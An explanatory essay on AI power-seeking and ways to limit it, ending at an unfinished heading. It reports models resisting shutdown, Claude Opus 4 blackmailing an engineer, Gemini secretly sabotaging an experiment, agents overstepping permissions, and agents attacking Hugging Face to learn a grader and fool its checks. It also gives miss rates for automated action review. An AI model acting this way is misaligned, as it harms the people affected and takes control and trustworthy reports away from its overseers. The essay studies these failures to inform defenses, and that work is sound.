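Some of the best-known evidence of power-seeking comes from experiments in 2025 in which AI models faced being shut down or replaced. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, had models solve simple maths problems on a computer that was due to shut down partway through. Several models sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism so that they could finish.

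Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that the instructions were ambiguous. The models had to complete the problems and allow the shutdown, and couldn't do both. When the researchers stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared in their tests. Palisade agreed that the wording made a large difference, but replied with further experiments in which some models still interfered despite explicit instructions not to.

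In these experiments, staying on was useful for the task, which fits Omohundro's argument about the chess-playing robot. But finishing a few maths problems gives a model only a weak and temporary reason to stay on. If one clear sentence stops the model from resisting shutdown, survival probably wasn't a goal in itself.

Newer models still don't always stop when told to. In SysAdmin, Azarm and colleagues sometimes sent the agent a security alert, with the correct verification code, ordering it to abandon its work. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 60 to 70% of the alerts. The 0 to 5% rates exclude these refusals because the researchers scored resistance to changed goals separately.

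Opus refused on the grounds that the alert came as an ordinary user message and that an attacker could have copied the code from its original instructions. GPT-5.2 refused and demanded a signed message, a form of proof the system didn't have. Such suspicion can protect an agent from prompt injection, so the refusals are weak evidence that the models refused in order to keep running. The refusals still matter to deployers, because an agent that mistakes a real order to stop for an attack will keep working.

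The blackmail experiments began with Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The model worked in a fictional company, where it learned from emails that a newer system might replace it and had private information about the engineer responsible. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*, it threatened to reveal this information in 84% of runs, even when told that its replacement would have similar values.

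That last detail fits poorly with the idea that an agent protects itself to protect its goals. A successor with similar values would pursue much the same goals, so the model had less reason to prevent the replacement. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic later said it believes the behaviour came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival. If so, the model was following a familiar story more than working out that power would be useful, though the blackmail would harm the engineer either way.

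Critics can object to these experiments much as they can to the shutdown tests. Anthropic designed the scenario so that the model could do little except blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. The threat, secret and deadline in the story strongly encourage blackmail, so the 84% rate is weak evidence of how often a model would behave this way in an ordinary office.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) largely accept this point about their own newer experiments in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They searched for scenarios that would produce bad behaviour and often tailored the details to particular models, so they warn against using the results to rank models. But a deployer can't control every email an agent will read, and some real situations contain the same pressures. They cite a case that nobody had designed as a test. An autonomous agent submitted code to matplotlib,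 a software library for drawing charts, and a volunteer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on the volunteer, apparently to make him change his mind and accept the code.

Newer models do better on the original scenario. Lynch and colleagues say Anthropic has reported substantial progress, and Gulf News reports that the company claims to have completely removed the behaviour from its newer models. But developers can train against a scenario once it is well known, so new scenarios are a better test.

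In one of the new tests, an AI company plans an experiment that will remove a model's internal representations of its own thoughts. The agent running the experiment has already objected and been overruled. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs. In 11 of those it did so secretly, for example by making the experiment appear to run normally while leaving the model unchanged. Of the 11 other models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, and only once. The others interfered without permission in 2 to 13 of their 20 runs, but told the team what they had done.

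Gemini tried to stop an experiment it disapproved of, using access that the fictional company had already given it. It wasn't trying to finish its task or improve its score. This was a serious failure even though Gemini gained no power. An agent that already has broad access can overrule people without acquiring more, so granting and seeking power can't be assessed separately in practice.

In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini's output included a remark that the situation might be a test, more often than any other model's did. Gemini secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so there is little sign that suspicion caused the sabotage. Twenty runs are also too few to show that the other models are unlikely to sabotage secretly, because even zero cases in 20 runs can't rule out a rate as high as about 14%.

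### What agents have done on real systems

Incidents on real systems don't have the artificial scenarios of these experiments, but they are much harder to interpret. Anthropic describes a case from its own use of Claude Code in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information. Claude chose a role that would have granted full administrative control of the company's cloud account. An automated check detected the mismatch and blocked the action.

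This looks like the behavior ToolPrivBench tests for, but in actual use. The broad role would have included the right to read the bills, so Claude was most likely trying to complete the task and paid too little attention to what else the role allowed. In its brief account, Anthropic gives no motive and doesn't say whether the access was for Claude or for somebody else. In another of Anthropic's examples, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public website. In both examples, Claude overreached after something failed, and neither suggests that it wanted to keep any access.

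In October 2026, Anthropic reported further cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) describes one from July. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been assigned to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a form suggesting that it might have information about a case. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

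In a separate case, Claude submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Anthropic says most of the behaviour it found was "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. The company is changing Claude's training to make this less likely.

Submitting a false tip gives an AI no useful power. Claude seems to have been doing the odd task it had been given, without considering that real detectives might read the result. Anthropic had also made this possible by letting a model that was making up its own tasks submit forms on live websites. Persistence could still become dangerous in a more capable agent, because it might try to work around any restriction people place on it.

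In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The incident comes closest to the behaviour theorists fear. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined it at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had begun exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release.

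Each agent's task was to break into a test program through one particular weakness. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, so many agents had an impossible task. They soon found another way to work out the correct answers, but they believed that a grader would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked. In fact OpenAI wasn't using such a grader, and the agents could have got perfect scores by submitting the answers they already had.

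Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Ninety-seven were seeking information about the grader or access to it, and 89 were seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. Learning about the grader was the main goal for about 60. The simplest explanation is that the agents sought access to score well.

But 66 of the 100 also showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or login details, often without a clear idea of how these would help. This is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, because general-purpose access could help with whatever the agents tried next. They had learned or worked out that more access was useful, even though their final goal was only a passing grade.

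There is less evidence that the agents wanted to survive or to hold power permanently. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts, so that others could learn from the results. An agent whose strongest goal was its own survival or success would be very unlikely to do that. The agents also rarely discussed hiding from people. Their reasoning about concealment was mostly about fooling automated graders and security checks.

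But the group's power outlasted its members. One agent whose time was running out passed its notes to a newer one, which then directed the work of hundreds of others. By the end of the period the investigators studied, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's shared systems. A group can accumulate power this way even if none of its members is trying to preserve itself, and tests of one agent at a time, such as SysAdmin, wouldn't detect it.

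Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that it should continue because its own task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. Ethical doubts rarely stopped an agent, though at least one refused to join and another vetoed a plan to email a real person under false pretences. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six transcripts in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried to.

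The figures on motives are rough. The investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail, and the model that produced them, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. An agent's written reasoning may also differ from what drives its actions. The finding about the grader is also supported by the agents' behaviour, since they spent days on projects to deceive or tamper with the grader before most of them turned to Hugging Face. The investigation did not cover how training had produced this behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse for the same score.

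## Limiting an agent's access to the task

Limits on access work against both careless and power-seeking agents, because an agent can't delete a database it can't reach. Companies couldn't reset their staff's permissions for every task, but an agent's task usually arrives as text, so a program can read it and propose permissions in about a second.

### From a request to a temporary credential

Suppose the office manager at the architecture firm types, "Move Thursday's site meeting to Friday and email the contractor about it." With the one-button set-up, the assistant would have access to the whole workspace. With task-based permissions, the request first goes to a separate program that the assistant can't change. This program picks the permissions the request needs from a fixed list. Here it picks reading the calendar, editing the calendar and sending mail to outsiders, and leaves out reading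 mail, deleting files and sharing folders.

The program then checks its choice against a limit an administrator set for the manager's role. If office managers may do all three things, a credential service issues a token that allows only those three and expires after, say, 15 minutes. Platforms can already do some of this. Parkinson and colleagues point out that GitHub can issue tokens that last an hour and work only for named repositories and permissions.

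The assistant moves the meeting and sends the email, and the calendar and mail services check the token each time. If the invitation contains a planted instruction to forward the manager's mail, the assistant may try to obey, but the mail service will reject the request because the token can't read mail. The token stops working after 15 minutes, so a copy left in a file would then be useless, unlike the token the PocketOS agent found. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends going further and issuing a new short-lived credential for each operation.

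This token still lets the assistant write to any outsider, not just the contractor. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes a stricter system that aims to authorise only the operations a request implies. This system depends on the request stating the task. If a user writes "read this file and follow the instructions", the agent has to turn the instructions into a complete request first, or the system should block the operations that follow.

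### How well can a program read a task?

In September 2026, Halil Burak Noyan tested the idea in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*. The test used 600 invented tasks from six departments of an invented company, each labelled with the minimum permissions it needed from a list of 15. Noyan weighted each permission 1, 2 or 3 according to its risk, and the weights totalled 31 points. A small language model learned from 500 of the tasks and then predicted the permissions for the other 100.

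Limits for each department removed 27.9% of the points compared with granting everything, and adding the model's predictions raised this to 84.4%. But this measure also counts the removal of permissions that a task needed, so a program that granted nothing would score 100%.

The unneeded access that remains is a better guide. Noyan's figures imply that the model granted about 4.9 points per task, of which only 0.5 were unneeded. Department limits alone left about 22 points, up to 18 of them unneeded. So having the model read each task removed nearly all the excess that came from giving every task in a department the same access.

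However, 23% of tasks lost at least one permission they needed. When that happens, the agent either fails the task or stops to ask someone for more access. Before the experiment, Noyan had decided that for real use, fewer than 10% of tasks should lose a needed permission and at least 90% of grants should be correct, averaged across permissions. No setting met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model, withheld a needed permission from only 11% of tasks but granted an unneeded one to 42%. At the same thresholds, the small model's figures were 21% and 23%.

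At 100 tasks a day, a failure rate of 23% means 23 interruptions. That is far fewer than the 200 prompts in the developer's day, but each one holds up work that someone is waiting for. The quickest permanent fix is to go back to a broad role, but this loses the benefit of limited access for every task. Extending access for only the task that failed would avoid this.

All of Noyan's tasks were harmless, so the results don't show how the model would handle a request meant to mislead it. The training and test tasks also came from the same six departments. Some of the errors came from the list of permissions. A single permission to read databases covered both harmless and highly sensitive data, and it accounted for a quarter of the unneeded grants. Noyan expects finer permissions to help more than a better model, but someone would have to define them and keep them up to date.

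Real requests are often vaguer than test ones. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents on requests that left out important details and reported that 55.8 to 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary, mostly because the agents guessed. A program that sets permissions from the same requests would have to guess too. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* asked models to set file permissions for 120 terminal tasks. According to Tu and Tu, even leading models withheld access the tasks needed while granting access they didn't.

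Agents also give too much access to other agents. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) reports that when one Qwen model assigned work to helper agents, the file and folder access it granted had a precision of only 35.4%, meaning that most of it was unnecessary. The researchers then trained the model on checked example runs in which another model had followed a written procedure listing what each step needed, but they left the procedures out of the training data. This training raised the precision to 59.5% and the share of tasks completed from 45.0% to 56.6%, so tighter access doesn't always mean fewer completed tasks.

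Training such models is difficult partly because a successful run shows which permissions an agent used but not which ones it needed. *Aletheia* (2026) removes one permission at a time, reruns the task from the same starting point and checks whether the result still passes its tests. With 15 permissions, that takes 16 runs per task, including the original. The method can also mislead when either of two permissions would be enough, because each looks unnecessary while the agent still has the other.

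Add-on skills can be cut back in a similar way. Wu and colleagues' *SkillScope* found over-privileged actions in 6,590 of 68,312 skills, or nearly 10%. It then changed skills so that these actions ran only when a request called for them, which prevented 88.56% of the over-privileged actions that had occurred in its tests. The agents still completed all the legitimate tasks.

### Making greater access harder to keep

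Permissions computed at the start of a task can't cover needs that appear later, such as when the coding assistant that was summarising issues has to fix a failing build. Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, which lets an agent ask for more access as it works but makes greater access harder to get and keep.

The agent starts with a small baseline. Its owner sets an outer limit on what it may request, and the organisation bans some combinations entirely. Within those limits, extra access uses up a budget that slowly refills:

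cost per minute = risk factor × Σ (power × repetition factor)

The power factor is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The risk factor depends on how many of three things the session has involved: untrusted input, private data, and the ability to change or send things outside. It is 1.5 for one of them and 3 for two, and the system refuses any request that would add the third. The repetition factor starts at 1 and rises with each recent request. Access expires after at most an hour for reading and 20 minutes for writing.

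In the example that Parkinson and colleagues simulate, the assistant has read public issues, which count as untrusted input. Permission to read the project's code adds 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 points a minute. Write access also lets the assistant reach the outside world, so the two permissions together add (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 points a minute. The assistant reads for six minutes to find the fault, then gets write access for six minutes, then gives up both permissions. The total is 93 points, including a small addition for the second request. Holding both permissions for 20 minutes from the start would have added 240.

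The budget also limits an agent that ignores the prices. If it starts with 600 points and gains 5 a minute, the agent can spend at most 900 in an hour. Reading a private repository uses at least 3 points a minute in this example, so the agent can keep at most five open on average over that hour. But copying a repository may take only seconds, so limiting how much access the agent has and for how long doesn't limit how much harm it can do. Parkinson and colleagues therefore want organisations to ban actions nobody can undo, or require approval for each one.

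Elastic least privilege mainly removes access that an agent keeps after the purpose for it has ended. It is still a proposal, and nobody has shown that agents will use such a budget sensibly. In the October 2026 test of privilege labels, showing agents each tool's label mostly delayed their use of broad tools, so enforcing the budget would probably matter more than displaying the labels.

The rules would also block some legitimate work. The ban on combinations lasts for the whole session because an agent may remember private data after losing access to it. A developer who wants to move private code into a public project would therefore need an exception. An owner who gets many such requests might raise the budget until it never runs out, and nobody would notice that the limit no longer worked.

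### Authority through other agents

A group of agents can have too much authority even if each agent's permissions are perfect. Suppose the architecture firm uses two agents to handle its bills.

| Agent | Can read | Can do |
|---|---|---|
| Mail agent | Suppliers' emails | Add rows to the payment list |
| Payment agent | Payment list | Pay every bill on the list |

The mail agent can't pay anyone, and the payment agent never reads messages from outsiders. But the mail agent can trigger a payment by adding a row, so a supplier's email with a wrong total could cost the firm money. Checking the permissions one at a time wouldn't reveal this risk, because no single permission connects an email to the bank account.

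Least autonomy, a principle that Parisel proposes, counts what an agent can achieve through others. An agent's effective autonomy consists of its own actions plus those of every agent it can significantly influence. Influence requires that one agent can write something the other reads, or that the two can exchange messages:

mail agent = {read email, add rows} ∪ {read list, pay bills}

payment agent = {read list, pay bills}

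The payment agent gains nothing here because it writes nothing that the mail agent reads.

Parisel decides which influence matters by scoring how far apart two resources are in the organisation. The score is 1/2 if they belong to different divisions, 1/8 if they share a division but not a department, and 1/32 if they share both. It is multiplied by up to 2 for sensitive resources. A system fails if one agent's effective autonomy spans too great a distance, if one agent influences another without explicit permission, or if two agents can defeat a control together.

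In Parisel's example, one agent supplies evidence and another uses it to decide whether the first gets access to a resource. Each agent scores 0.22, below the limit of 0.5, so each passes alone. The pair fails because the first agent can influence the decision about its own access.

The architecture firm could fix its problem by having a person approve new suppliers and unusually large bills. An email could then no longer trigger those payments directly, but the payments would have to wait for approval. Keeping the analysis up to date takes more work. A computer can easily check the 2,450 ordered pairs that fifty agents form, but people have to record every shared file, message channel and approval correctly and update the record when anything changes.

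Parisel's method also raises false alarms by design, because it assumes that any two agents that can exchange messages can influence each other. A security team that tires of the warnings may raise the threshold until the warnings stop. The method also can't count channels nobody knows about. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated, so a map of the intended connections wouldn't have shown them exchanging messages.

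A simpler measure is to stop an agent from holding two permissions that are dangerous together, and *AgentCap* (2026) includes rules that do this. Noyan tested three such rules with the task-reading model switched off. They removed 11.5 to 13.6% of the risk-weighted access in three departments, but blocked 6 to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 needed at most one permission from the forbidden pair. The rules blocked them because the department as a whole was allowed both.

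Checking the pair only when an agent tries to use both permissions should avoid most of these refusals, but Noyan did not test this. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* reviewed 89 sources and named the main unsolved problems as checking authorization at the moment an agent acts and limiting its combined authority.

### Automated review of actions

An agent can also misuse a permission that its task needs. For example, an agent with write access to fix a build can delete the wrong branch. Automated review deals with this by judging individual actions. In March 2026, Anthropic explained how Claude Code's auto mode does this.

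Many actions don't require review. The agent can read and search files freely because this doesn't change anything. It can also edit files inside the project folder, where version control lets the user inspect and undo the edits. Narrow user-written rules, such as permission to run a code formatter, still apply. The review covers most other actions, including shell commands, web requests, the use of outside tools, changes to files outside the project folder and the creation of helper agents.

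A separate model then reviews the action in up to two stages. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might bias its decision. In the first stage, it gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reasons about the same information in a second stage before deciding.

Anthropic tested this on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary use, 52 real cases in which Claude had overeagerly gone beyond what the user authorised, and 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

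| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the review much less annoying but also less safe. Suppose 100,000 actions include 100 overeager ones. The second stage prevents about 8,100 mistaken blocks and lets about 10 more overeager actions through, or one for every 780 blocks it prevents. If the delay from a mistaken block costs $1, the second stage is worthwhile only when the average overeager action does less than about $780 of damage. The damage may stay below that on a disposable copy of a project, but not on a production database.

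The sample had only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. Results also depend heavily on the test. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a much higher miss rate on tasks designed to be ambiguous, but in a later test that Willison quotes, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three newer Claude models in auto mode.

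Automated review removes one cause of excess authority because auto mode suspends the broad standing rules that people write when they are tired of permission prompts. The agent keeps the credentials it already has, but the review can stop it from looking for more. Anthropic gives the example of blocking an agent from searching files for other tokens after a login error, which is close to what happened at PocketOS.

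Auto mode also reviews handovers between agents. A helper agent would treat the main agent's instructions as the user's own request, so auto mode checks them first and can refuse the handover. When the helper finishes, auto mode checks its actions again, but it can then only warn the main agent.

A mistaken block usually leads to just one retry, because the agent looks for another way to do the work. Users also have to list the websites, storage and services their organisation trusts, since by default auto mode trusts only the current project's repository. Deployers have less reason to switch off auto mode than to switch off prompts. According to the company blog Hyrax, Anthropic's data show that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode. But a team may still bypass auto mode if it keeps blocking routine releases.

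### Isolation, undo and backups

Isolation means running an agent in a sealed environment, or sandbox, that contains only the files, programs and network connections its work requires. This removes access the agent would otherwise get from its surroundings. If PocketOS's agent had run in a sandbox without the file that held the company's token, it could not have got the token from that file, even though nobody at the company knew how much the token could do.

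*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how such restrictions affected 12 coding agents on 89 tasks. The agents ran first without restrictions and then with limits like those at large companies. Under the strictest limits, an agent could reach only approved websites, could write only to a small part of the disk and had no administrator rights. The restrictions lowered every agent's success rate, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and raised its running costs, by 16.0 to 167.3%.

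The limits made seven of the 89 tasks impossible, which could account for up to 7.9 points of the loss. Davidovich and colleagues also didn't tell the agents about the limits, so the agents discovered them only when a command failed. The additional failures were mostly wrong answers or attempts that ran out of time. Agents that knew the limits in advance might waste less effort.

These results are a poor estimate of what a sandbox tailored to the task would cost, because the limits were the same for every task. But a tailored sandbox takes more upkeep. Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but demanding to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability and some work needs access to the network or the rest of the computer. A deployer whose bill more than doubles, or whose agent fails whenever it needs a new tool, has a reason to remove the sandbox.

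Isolation also has to be set up correctly. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* tested four popular agent platforms and found that several protections failed. On all four, the code that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that handled incoming text. Operating systems have long separated such functions, and agent platforms could do the same. For now, running these platforms safely takes detailed knowledge that many users don't have.

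When an agent needs the right to delete things, the deployer can reduce the potential damage without removing any authority by making deletion reversible. In the calendar assistant's table, the right to delete shared files had a 0.5% chance of causing 40,000 dollars of damage, for an expected harm of 200 dollars a year. If the firm could restore the previous day's files and lose only 2,000 dollars of work, the expected harm would be 10 dollars a year. The calendar assistant still shouldn't have this right, because it has no use for it. But an agent that saves the firm 50 dollars a year by clearing out old files would now be worth having.

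A delay before deletion takes effect, like the one Railway introduced, gives people time to notice a mistake, but it also means paying to store unwanted data a little longer, and it is a problem when someone needs data deleted immediately. Backups protect against mistakes that people notice later, provided the agent can't reach them with its credentials. The agent at PocketOS could reach the company's recent backups.

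Separate backups cost money to store, and someone has to practise restoring them to check that they work. A company can skip both for years without noticing any difference, so they are easy to cut. Backups also can't undo payments, data leaks or sent emails, so an agent that can email outsiders needs tighter limits than one that can only edit drawings.

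## Goals that give an agent less reason to gain power

Developers can limit an agent's access only so much, because an agent that can't change anything or contact anyone is rarely much use. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *The Shutdown Problem* that it would be hard to keep capable agents from ever having the means to resist shutdown, and that doing so would make them less useful. He concludes that developers should look for motives that give agents no reason to resist.

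Most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, and training a model to prefer narrower tools doesn't directly address that. Several proposals change how an agent values outcomes or chooses between plans, so that staying on or gaining power helps it less. Few have been tested on language models.

### Agents that are unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that wants whatever is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It is considering an action with value U to the person, where U may be negative. The robot can act at once, bypassing its off switch, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also tell the person its plan and wait for them to allow the action or switch it off.

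A well-informed, rational person allows the action only if U is positive, so waiting is worth either U or 0, whichever is higher. If the robot doesn't wait, it has to make one choice for every value U might have. Writing E for the average over the robot's beliefs, we get:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the best the robot can do alone. The inequality holds because max(U, 0) is never below U or 0, so its average can't be below the average of either.

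Suppose U is equally likely to be +10 or −10. Acting at once is worth 0 on average, the same as switching off. If the robot waits, the person allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 5 on average. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone, even without a rule about off switches.

This reason weakens as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 90% sure that U is +10, acting is worth 8 and waiting is worth 9. At 99%, the values are 9.8 and 9.9. A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting.

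Human error can then make waiting worse than acting. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, and the robot thinks the action is good with probability p:

value of waiting = 10 × (p − e)

value of acting = 10 × (2p − 1)

Waiting is better than acting only if the robot expects the person to be wrong less often than it would be itself (e < 1 − p). A robot that is 90% sure should still consult someone who errs 5% of the time, but not someone who errs 20% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

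Adults who review agents may not be reliable enough either. The testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped only 13.6% of bad actions. If a reviewer did the same and wrongly refused 2% of good actions, waiting would be worth 7.96 to the robot that is 90% sure, slightly less than the 8 it gets by acting.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that a request to shut down is evidence that something is wrong. Suppose people ask a robot to stop in 90% of cases where its action is bad and 5% of cases where it is good. A robot that was 90% sure its action was good should be only 33% sure after such a request, so it should stop. But a robot that was 99.9% sure would still be 98% sure, and would carry on.

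The main objection is that the guarantee depends on the robot having the right beliefs. As *The Veto Variable* notes, Carey showed that an agent with mistaken beliefs about people's values or rationality can resist correction even within this framework. Developers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because it would then be too unsure to do useful work. And if the robot could learn what the person wants in another way, such as by reading their messages, it might disable the switch, read the messages and decide for itself.

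This result is still mostly theoretical. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland et al., 2026) lists only three shutdown proposals with experimental support, and the off-switch game isn't one of them. The game also assumes that the robot knows who is pressing the switch. An agent that thinks an attacker sent the shutdown request learns nothing from it about what its user wants. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a shutdown test for language-model agents, reports that the agents' stated reasons for not complying include doubts about the request's authority.

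### A penalty for gaining abilities

Attainable utility preservation lowers an agent's reward when an action changes how well it could pursue other goals. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, developed the method to limit side effects. In a simplified form:

adjusted reward = R(a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(nothing)

R(a) is the ordinary reward for action a. Qᵢ(a) is how well the agent could do at some other goal i after taking that action, and Qᵢ(nothing) is how well it could do at that goal after doing nothing. The number λ sets how strict the penalty is.

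Suppose an assistant has to list free calendar slots. It can use its calendar access, or it can make itself an administrator and produce a slightly better list. The table uses three other goals and sets λ to 2.

| Action | Ordinary reward | Ability at other goals | Penalty | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 4, 3, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Use calendar access | 10 | 4, 3, 4 | 2 × 1/10 = 0.2 | 9.8 |
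| Become administrator | 11 | 9, 8, 8 | 2 × 15/10 = 3 | 8 |

The assistant now does better with its calendar access. If λ were 0.5, it would still make itself an administrator, and if λ were above 100, it would do nothing.

Turner found that agents became more cautious even when the other goals were randomly generated, presumably because an action with large effects changes the agent's ability to pursue many goals. Since power is useful for many goals, the method can detect when an agent is gaining power by measuring changes in that ability.

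Turner tested the method only in simulated worlds. These included gridworlds, where an agent moves around a small grid, and more complex worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live and die by simple rules. The agents avoided side effects and still did their intended tasks. But the method doesn't guarantee any particular rate of harm, and someone has to choose λ. It also requires estimating how well the agent could pursue each of the other goals, and that estimate is much harder to make for an agent with a web browser than for one on a small grid.

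In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) tested a related penalty on language models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played a text adventure from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of games with moral choices. Five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each available action on matters such as harm and honesty. The further an action's scores were from those of the least harmful option, the larger the penalty. The system raised λ after ethical violations and lowered it otherwise, to keep violations near a target.

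| Setting | Ethical violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the least harmful option | 0% | 35.0 |

The loosest target cut violations by about 40% without reducing the reward, but the strictest reduced the reward by about a quarter. These are averages over ten runs that varied considerably. The penalty also measured moral concerns instead of the agent's abilities, so the experiment doesn't show that attainable utility preservation would stop a language model from gaining power. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes, since it becomes stricter only after something has gone wrong.

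If developers can write down the rules an agent should follow, they can penalise violations directly. *RLVP* (2026) trained language-model agents on simulated administration and customer-service tasks with rules such as reading a record before changing it. Agents rewarded only for results learned to do the tasks but broke the rules. Penalising each violation nearly eliminated rule-breaking, while success rates stayed high. Attainable utility preservation is meant for harms that nobody thought to write a rule about.

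But it can miss some of those too. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that the method protects the agent's own options. If the architects' assistant sends a client's private plans to a competitor, the assistant may still be just as able to pursue its other goals, so the penalty could be close to zero.

### Choosing a good plan instead of the best one

An agent that searches for the highest possible score is likely to exploit any flaws in the scoring. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found this in gridworlds with a visible score and a hidden measure of safety. Optimising the visible score reliably raised it, but didn't improve the hidden measure and sometimes made it worse.

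A quantilizer searches less hard for the best action. It starts with a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take and how likely each one is. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps a top fraction, such as 10%, and picks one at random. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by MIRI, a research institute that studies AI risk, describes MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor's proof that the expected harm from this is at most ten times the expected harm from acting on the base distribution. With the top 1%, it is at most 100 times.

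The limit follows because the quantilizer discards 90% of the base distribution, which makes each remaining action ten times as likely. Suppose people would seize extra computers in one case out of 10,000, and a flawed score ranks this above every other action. An agent that maximises the score will do it every time, but the quantilizer will do it once in 1,000 cases.

The guarantee limits harmful actions only if they are rare in the base distribution. If developers started from one of the models that picked over-broad tools in more than 30% of ToolPrivBench scenarios, a limit of ten times that rate would exceed 100% and give no protection. Even a rare disaster can be too harmful to make ten times more likely.

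Taylor also showed that quantilizers do badly in repeated games, partly because the limits on each choice multiply. If an agent makes five choices in a row, each from the top 10%, each choice can be up to 10 times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so a particular sequence can be up to 100,000 times as likely.

Telling an agent to accept any good enough plan wouldn't give the same protection, since building another agent that maximises the score may be a good enough plan. A quantilizer would rarely choose that plan if it is rare in the base distribution.

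The closest parallel in language models is best-of-N sampling, in which a program generates N answers and keeps the one a scoring model rates highest. When N is 10, no answer can become more than ten times as likely as before, the same limit as for the top 10%. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that this method can still select answers that exploit the score if the scoring is reliable only for typical answers. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that results move further from the ideal as scoring errors grow and the penalty for departing from the original model weakens. This result supports staying close to ordinary behaviour, but it concerns answer quality and doesn't test whether a quantilizer would stop an agent from seeking access.

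### Goals with a time limit

An agent has less use for power if its goal ends soon. Suppose it would take an agent ten minutes to gain administrator access, which would then let it work twice as fast. Gaining access would save 140 minutes on a five-hour task, but it would waste time on any task that would otherwise take less than 20 minutes.

Cullen and colleagues mention a 2022 proposal by Dalrymple to give agents time-bounded goals, so that they prefer to shut down after a certain period. If an agent doesn't care what happens after its deadline, it has no reason to gain power that would be useful only after that. This fits Krakovna and Kramar's theorem about shutdown, which assumes a patient agent.

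A time limit gives an agent less reason to gain power only if training produces a goal that really ends at the deadline and power takes a long time to gain. At PocketOS, the agent found a powerful token and could use it immediately. A time limit also doesn't make an agent accept an early shutdown. Some models in Palisade's experiment resisted shutdown when they had only a few maths problems left.

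The main objection to time-bounded goals is that many valuable jobs take months. A company could split these jobs into short tasks for separate agents, but the agents might pass on what they had gained, as one did in the attack on Hugging Face. Cullen and colleagues also don't include time-bounded goals in their list of proposals with experimental support.

### No preference about when shutdown happens

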